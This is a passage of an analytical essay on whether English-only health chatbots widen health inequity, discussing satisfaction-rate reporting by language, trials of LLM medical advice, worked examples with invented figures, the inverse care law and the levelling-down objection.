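The Google trial shows how few people a satisfaction rate can describe. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 5,960 people to a specially designed chatbot or a basic one. Only 1,656 of them (28%) started a conversation, and the main analysis covers 802. Of the people who used the specially designed chatbot and answered the survey, 74% were satisfied, compared with 62% for the basic one. That 74% comes to about 282 conversations. Roughly 4,770 people were offered the specially designed chatbot, so at most 6% of them are known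 to have been satisfied.

The true share who benefited is probably higher than 6%, since some satisfied people skip surveys. Some of those who never started may have had no appointment coming up. The comparison between the two chatbots is more reliable than the satisfaction rate alone, because similar proportions dropped out of both. But a hospital that expected 74% of its own patients to be satisfied would be expecting far too much, even if all of them spoke English.

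### What honest reporting needs

A health department can avoid most of these mistakes if the people who evaluate a tool report how many people it is meant for (the denominator), the results by language and the number of non-users. In the table below, Tool B's 80% satisfaction rate is broken down for the same invented district:

| Main language | People | Users | Non-users | Satisfied users | People served |
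|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 86% |
| Hindi | 60,000 | 38,000 | 22,000 | 80% | 51% |
| Santali | 30,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 | 35% | 3.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 80% | 40% |

Tool B was the better choice for the district, but it is nearly useless to Santali speakers, and neither the 80% nor the 40% shows this. The number of non-users matters as much as the satisfaction rate, because a tool that only 50 Santali speakers used could easily satisfy all 50.

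Someone also has to ask non-users, in a language they speak, why they don't use the tool. Some will have no phone and others will prefer a doctor, and translating the tool would help neither group. A developer can't identify non-users from its usage records, but a clinic often can. Many US clinics record each patient's preferred language, so they can compare their patient list, language included, with the list of account holders.

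For medical AI in general, McCullum, Agassi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans*, ask researchers to test whether a model works equally well for all the patients it is meant for. They also propose an open global database of how models perform in clinics across different populations. They collected 1,567 studies comparing language models with human experts and found that most authors worked in the United States, followed by China, and very few worked in Africa. The database would help only if clinics in Africa had the staff and money to contribute to it.

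### Cost, small samples and privacy

Interviewing people in more languages is expensive because pollsters have to translate and test each questionnaire and hire interviewers who speak the language. In 2023 Pew polled about 7,000 Asian adults in English and five other languages, according to Connecticut Public's *5 things to know about a major new Pew poll of Asians* (2023). It would be unreasonable to expect that of every survey, such as the chatbot survey, which took only a week. It would be cheaper to run a multilingual version every few years and use it to estimate how far off the English-only figures are. Surveys can also state who couldn't take part, as Pew did, at no extra cost.

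Testing a model in more languages is much cheaper than polling people, because researchers can ask it the same questions in each language. They usually already have a score for each language, since they need those scores to calculate the average.

Small samples are a more serious objection. If a survey includes 30 Vietnamese speakers and 40% of them use chatbots for health, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 22% to 58%. Publishing "40%" without the margin would mislead people more than publishing nothing. Pollsters can pool several years of surveys or recruit more people from a small group, as Pew Research Center did by inviting every Asian member of its panel. Where neither is possible, they can publish the number of people interviewed without the percentage, so that readers at least know that the group exists and that nobody has measured it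 properly.

Results by language can also threaten privacy. If a company reported that 12 people in a small county had asked about HIV in Amharic, neighbours might guess who they were. Companies can avoid this by publishing separate figures only for large groups and one combined total for "other languages". They already share general usage data in aggregate. Microsoft calculates AI use from aggregated, anonymised records, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to describe growth across regions and languages. National totals of health questions in each of the fifty most common languages would not identify anyone.

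Combining small languages to protect their speakers also hides those speakers again. A health department that wants to know how Amharic speakers in one county are faring would do better to ask them directly, through a clinic or community group they trust.

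## Whether an English-only health tool widens health inequity

People who speak English as a second language tend to be richer, and richer people are usually healthier. An English-only health tool that works well could therefore most benefit the people who need it least. The argument that this outcome is unjust depends on several separate claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

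### The argument

1. The tool improves the health of the people who use it.
2. Only English speakers can use it.
3. English speakers are already better off and healthier than other people.
4. Little of the benefit passes to anyone else.
5. Widening an avoidable gap in health is unjust.

If the four factual claims are true, the tool widens the health gap between rich and poor. If the moral claim is also true, the wider gap is a health inequity.

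An example with invented figures can show how much the gap might widen. In the country used earlier to explain the concentration index, which has five equal-sized wealth groups, 10% of people speak English. Suppose the yearly risk of a serious illness is 50 per 1,000 people in the poorest group and 30 per 1,000 in the richest, and the tool cuts its users' risk by a fifth. Every English speaker uses it and nobody else does.

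| Wealth group | Share who speak English | Risk before (per 1,000) | Risk after (per 1,000) | Cases prevented per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 1% | 50 | 49.9 | 100 |
| Second fifth | 2% | 45 | 44.8 | 180 |
| Middle fifth | 5% | 40 | 39.6 | 400 |
| Fourth fifth | 10% | 35 | 34.3 | 700 |
| Richest fifth | 32% | 30 | 28.1 | 1,920 |
| Average | 10% | 40 | 39.3 | 660 |

The average risk falls from 40 to 39.3 and no group is worse off, but the gap between the poorest and richest groups grows from 20 to 21.8. The richest fifth accounts for 58% of the prevented cases and the poorest fifth for 3%.

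In this example, the tool would also prevent more illness if its users were spread evenly across wealth groups. If the number of users stayed the same but included 10% of each group, the tool would prevent 4,000 cases in a country of five million instead of 3,300, because poorer users have more illness to prevent. The gap would shrink slightly, to 19.6.

The result depends on the tool working. If it instead raised its users' risk by a fifth, the gap would narrow to 18.2, because most of those harmed would be rich.

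### Trials with members of the public

Many people ask chatbots about their health, but there is little evidence that this makes them healthier. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

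Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the group without chatbots. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in that group. But when the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time.

The problems arose in the conversations between users and chatbots. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that in 16 the user's first message left out necessary information. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. People writing in a second language will probably leave out more, since most of the British participants were presumably writing in their first. All three models date from 2024, and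 newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, which would help more than extra medical knowledge.

The participants were also acting out invented illnesses. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long experiment with real patients at a large Chinese public hospital, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointment. Only 17% of them used it, and younger, male and employed patients were more likely to do so.

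Patients with access to the chatbot were less likely to get a prescription, by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and more likely to get a diagnostic test, by 2.7 points from 23%. This matches the chatbot's advice, which often warned about medicines but rarely about tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability. Patients with access were also 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though this could be chance, and they reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice. Fewer antibiotics may be a benefit in a country that overuses them, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone was healthier, and Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall.

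The best evidence that these tools improve health is for depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Across the studies, depressive symptoms fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. In one trial, college students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks improved more than students who only got information. The effect size was about 0.44, which means the average Woebot user did better than roughly 67% of the other group. The trial was short, and because college students are an advantaged group, even this success fits the pattern the argument describes.

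Two other large trials can't show whether a chatbot is better than none, because everyone in them had one. In the Google trial, 73.8% of people who used the specially designed chatbot felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57.0% of those who used the basic one. Tan and colleagues didn't measure participants' health afterwards. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces the same chatbot and taught half of them how to use it first. They had wanted to compare the chatbot with ordinary care, but there were too few doctors to provide that care.

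Evidence on using chatbots to check symptoms is even weaker. It comes mostly from what people say they would do, according to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies.

A 20% cut in the risk of serious illness is therefore a generous assumption. The gap widens in proportion to the benefit, so a tool that cut users' risk by 2% would raise the gap only from 20 to about 20.2. A benefit that small gives little reason for either alarm or the companies' enthusiasm.

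### Who else benefits

Survey evidence on schooling and wealth shows that English speakers in countries like India are better off. They are usually healthier too, but some illnesses are more common among the rich, as type 2 diabetes has long been in India. If the risks in the example were higher among the rich, at 50 per 1,000 in the richest group and 30 in the poorest, the same tool would narrow the gap from 20 to 16.9. An English-only diabetes app could therefore widen the overall gap in health less than an English-only app for pregnant women would.

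Most chatbots on sale in 2026 accept many languages, though they work less well in some, so people who don't speak English can use them. These people can also benefit when doctors, health workers or relatives use the tool for them. In the example, the gap would stay at 20 if 31% of the people without English in every wealth group got the full benefit, or if all of them got 31% of it. A tool that worked a third as well in Hindi as in English would therefore stop the gap widening, as long as poor Hindi speakers used it as much as rich ones.

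Translating a health tool probably wouldn't close the gap in risk between rich and poor. About 48% of the poorest fifth of Indian households have internet access, compared with 89% of the richest fifth. If people without English had the same rates of access, even a tool that worked perfectly in every language would widen the gap slightly, to 20.7. But the poorest group's risk would fall from 50 to 45.2, compared with 49.9 for an English-only tool. A government that looked only at the gap would think that translation had achieved little, even though it had prevented nearly 50 times as many cases among the poorest as the English-only tool would have.

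Help from intermediaries has the same weakness, because families with a fluent English speaker tend to be richer. Help from clinicians could reach poorer patients. In a Kenyan trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI assistant and followed their 9,691 patients for 14 days. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors.

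Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the failure rate was lower with the assistant, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The assistant improved the officers' notes and treatment plans, so it may have had benefits that didn't appear within two weeks. Its warnings can help only if busy clinicians read them, and officers often ignored the assistant. Of 1,000 serious warnings that experts reviewed, officers fully followed 195, and the experts thought that 716 of the officers' decisions were unjustified.

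Doctors could also pass on the benefit by learning from patients who had used a chatbot, then treating everyone differently. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing exposed doctors, who saw some patients with access to the chatbot, with doctors whose patients had no access. Patients without access got the same care from both groups, and the difference in practice disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. Chen and colleagues conclude that "unequal access to AI tools may translate directly into unequal benefits". But only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' patients had used the chatbot, so most of these doctors had little to learn from. The experiment also didn't measure whether benefits spread within families, which may matter more.

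Some benefits of an English-only tool reach people who don't use it. If a chatbot persuades English-speaking parents to vaccinate their children, the neighbours' children are less likely to catch measles. If it saves English speakers a clinic visit, someone else gets the appointment. These effects could matter for infections and overcrowded clinics, but not for strokes, which aren't contagious.

### Poor answers or none

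According to a 2024 analysis in the BMJ, a British medical journal, language models could narrow the divide in access to health information, but they might widen it in poorer countries because most worked badly in languages such as Vietnamese. When someone asked GPT-3.5 in Vietnamese about the symptoms of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, it answered with information about Parkinson's disease.

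Neil Pakenham-Walsh coordinates Healthcare Information For All (HIFA), a network that campaigns for access to reliable health information. In HIFA's *Health information for all* (2024), he replied that Vietnamese speakers had far less information than English speakers before chatbots existed, and that even an inaccurate model could greatly increase what they had. He expected the models to improve and thought the Parkinson's answer would do no harm, because anyone who asked about their heart would reject it, though a wrong answer that sounds right is more dangerous.

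The two sides partly address different questions. The BMJ analysis compares Vietnamese speakers with English speakers, while Pakenham-Walsh compares Vietnamese speakers with their own earlier situation. Both can be right, as in the example, where the poorest group becomes slightly healthier after the launch but the gap widens. Pakenham-Walsh's prediction has since come true for many languages, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

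Researchers have written much more about harms from language models to disadvantaged groups than about possible gains. Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to promote health equity*, took a random sample of papers that mentioned both language models and a term such as "bias" or "equity". They judged that 33 of the papers were about equity, and that 28 of those concentrated on harms. The sample ends in October 2023, but this imbalance may explain why the argument that poor answers are better than none is less familiar.

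Whether an error-prone health chatbot helps or harms people depends on what they would do without it. Suppose 100 people each have an emergency, and the chatbot recognises half of the emergencies and tells the other 50 people to stay at home. If everyone follows its advice, 50 get care. If the nearest hospital is a day away and none of them would otherwise have gone, the chatbot has helped 50 people. If 80 would have gone anyway, 30 fewer now get care.

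It is plausible that a health tool would recognise only half of emergencies. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The paper examines 15,555 health conversations with ChatGPT in four countries of the Global South. About one reply in five was high-risk when scored on its own. The high-risk share was 8–12% for general health information and 33–48% for questions about symptoms, conditions and care. In every country, more than half of users got at least one high-risk reply.

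Those ratings don't show what the same people would have done without ChatGPT, but the paper argues that advice in these countries is more likely to replace a clinician's care than to add to it. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* reports a survey in which 36% of AI users had decided against seeking care because of the AI's advice, though in some of those cases the advice was surely right.

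On balance, Pakenham-Walsh's reply is persuasive for general information and for places without clinics, but much weaker for urgent symptoms in a city, where the alternative to a poor answer is seeing a doctor.

### The inverse care law and the inverse equity hypothesis

In *The Inverse Care Law* (1971), Julian Tudor Hart, a GP in the Welsh village of Glyncorrwg, proposed that good medical care tends to be least available where it is most needed. He added that this holds more completely where market forces have more influence over care. Warren wrote in an obituary, *Julian Tudor Hart* (2018), that doctors and politicians were still quoting him more than 45 years later.

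The second half of the law fits language-based health tools well, because companies choose languages partly by the number of likely subscribers. Software should be easier to share than doctors, though, since a good doctor can live in only one village and serving another user costs a company very little. In the Kenyan trial the AI cost US$0.04 per patient. The main expense is adding and testing a language, which a company has to pay for before any of its speakers benefit.

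The inverse equity hypothesis describes how the gap between rich and poor changes over time, whereas Tudor Hart's law describes a fixed state. In *Explaining trends in inequities*, Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000) proposed that new health programmes reach richer people first, so gaps in coverage, illness and death grow, then narrow once the rich have little left to gain and the poor get access. In three sets of Brazilian data on child health, gaps widened in some periods and narrowed in others, while the health of rich and poor children improved throughout.

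In a later test across many more countries, *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2018) used 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries to compare the share of births in health facilities across fifths of the population by wealth. The gaps were widest where about half of all births took place in a facility. At low coverage, the richest fifth was far ahead of everyone else. Above about 60%, the poorest fifth lagged behind the rest. Victora and colleagues recommend removing barriers that hold back most people when coverage is low, and helping the particular groups left behind when it is high.

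If health chatbots follow the same course, a gap that widens in 2026 might later narrow. But an English-only tool can't narrow it much. In the example, the tool can reach only 10% of the country and 1% of the poorest group unless people learn English or the company adds languages. The gap could also fail to narrow for other reasons.

The rich may keep gaining from chatbots indefinitely, because chatbots can always get better, whereas the share of births in hospital can't exceed 100%. Companies release new models every few months. *An evaluation of the emerging interventions against Respiratory Syncytial Virus*, a paper on a lung infection in children, describes this problem in countries that promote several health programmes at once. The rich benefit from each new programme, and the gap between rich and poor keeps growing. English-speaking subscribers might get chatbots that read their medical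 records and scans before Bengali speakers get a reliable answer about a fever.

How people receive a service can also affect health inequity. In part of Matlab, in rural Bangladesh, a research centre provides extra health care. According to *Does health intervention improve socioeconomic inequalities of neonatal, infant and child mortality?*, the gap between rich and poor there narrowed over time for child deaths but widened for newborn deaths. The researchers suggest that this may be because the centre moved maternity care in 1996 from people's homes to clinics, which richer women used more. An English-only app is like a clinic in that people have to get to it themselves, whereas a tool that a health worker brings to the house is more like the earlier maternity care.

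Governments can also reverse the usual order and reach the poorest people first. Peru introduced new vaccines first in its poorest regions, according to *Trends in coverage following an equity-oriented strategy for introducing new vaccines*. A health ministry could do the same by launching a chatbot in Santali or Bhojpuri before English. But a vaccine works in much the same way in every region, while a chatbot may perform worst in the languages of the poorest people, so launching it untested could give them the least safe version first.

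### The levelling-down objection

An English-only tool may still be worth offering even if it widens the health gap. Withdrawing the tool in the example would bring the gap back down to 20, but in a country of five million, 3,300 more people would fall seriously ill each year, including 100 in the poorest group, and nobody would be healthier. If equality matters in itself, a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off must be an improvement in at least one way. Many people find this absurd, and Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, called the argument the levelling-down objection.

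Some defenders of equality accept that conclusion. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that levelling down can be better in one respect and still be much worse overall, because equality is only one of the things that matter. On this view, a health ministry could call the wider gap unjust and still launch the tool, because the injustice alone doesn't determine what it should do.

Parfit was drawn to the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. On this view a wider gap isn't bad in itself, so there is no reason to withhold the tool, but there is a strong reason to translate it. A company might have to choose between improving the English version, which would prevent 1,500 more cases among the richest, and adding a language, which would prevent 1,000 among the poorest. It should add the language if preventing a case among the poorest matters at least one and a half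 times as much. The view leaves open the hard question of how much more it matters.

A more practical reply is that the company could add languages instead of withholding the tool. A gap counts as an inequity only if it is avoidable, and a company can usually avoid this one by adding languages. Starting with English may therefore be quite reasonable, and the complaint is about stopping there. If no money for other languages exists anywhere, the gap is not avoidable in the relevant sense, and the argument's moral premise fails.

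The objection also assumes that the tool leaves non-users no worse off, which may be false. Suppose a health system pays for the chatbot by closing its telephone advice line, and this raises the risk for people who don't speak English by 1%. The country as a whole would still have fewer cases, but the poorest group would have about 400 more per million people, because closing the line would cause 495 extra cases and the chatbot would prevent only 100. Keeping the line open would make the poorest healthier, so it can't be levelling down. An English-only tool does most harm in this case, which could easily happen in a health system that is short of money.

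### Who should pay

Either users can learn English or someone can make the tool work in their language. Teaching English is a slow and expensive health policy, though a government might want to pay for lessons anyway for their other benefits, such as higher pay for many people. If an adult needs 500 hours of study, ten million speakers of one language need five billion hours. Even at $1 an hour, that would cost $5 billion, far more than adding the language to an existing chatbot, and people who are ill now can't wait for the lessons to work.

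Teaching people to use the tool is much cheaper. In the trial by Li and colleagues, videos of up to 30 seconds showed people how to start, steer and end a conversation. The group that used them scored 2.95 out of 5 for awareness of their health needs, compared with 2.34 for the others. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger people, but city dwellers gained more than villagers, so the lessons may narrow the age gap but widen the gap between cities and villages.

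Developers can add a language more cheaply than anyone else, but a rule requiring them to support every language before launch could lead them not to launch at all. That would deprive English speakers of the tool without helping anyone else. Pierson and colleagues argue that markets are unlikely to provide enough incentive to build tools for underserved people, and that governments should fill the gap through research grants and purchasing. A health ministry buying a chatbot, for example, can refuse to pay until the company shows that its advice is safe in each of the country's main languages.

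Public money alone doesn't guarantee that health tools work for disadvantaged people. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* (Smith, Ayre and colleagues, 2026) examines decision aids, which explain the benefits and harms of treatments to patients. In one large review of trials, only 11% of the aids were made for, or tested with, socially disadvantaged people. The Netherlands funds decision aids generously, but the ones its patients find online are hard to understand for people who read poorly, and such people had no part in designing them. Smith and colleagues want developers to involve them before deciding what to build, and governments to invest in national websites and in getting people online.

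A developer or health system probably owes more to people who have less choice. A private app that competes with many others owes Bengali speakers less than a public health service does when it makes a chatbot the only way to book a doctor. The public service's patients can't go elsewhere, and they have usually paid for it through their taxes.

For very small languages, teaching speakers English might cost less than building and testing a reliable medical chatbot in their language. Five hundred hours of lessons for each of 1,000 speakers would cost $500,000 at $1 an hour. Training a few bilingual health workers to use an English chatbot would cost less than either.
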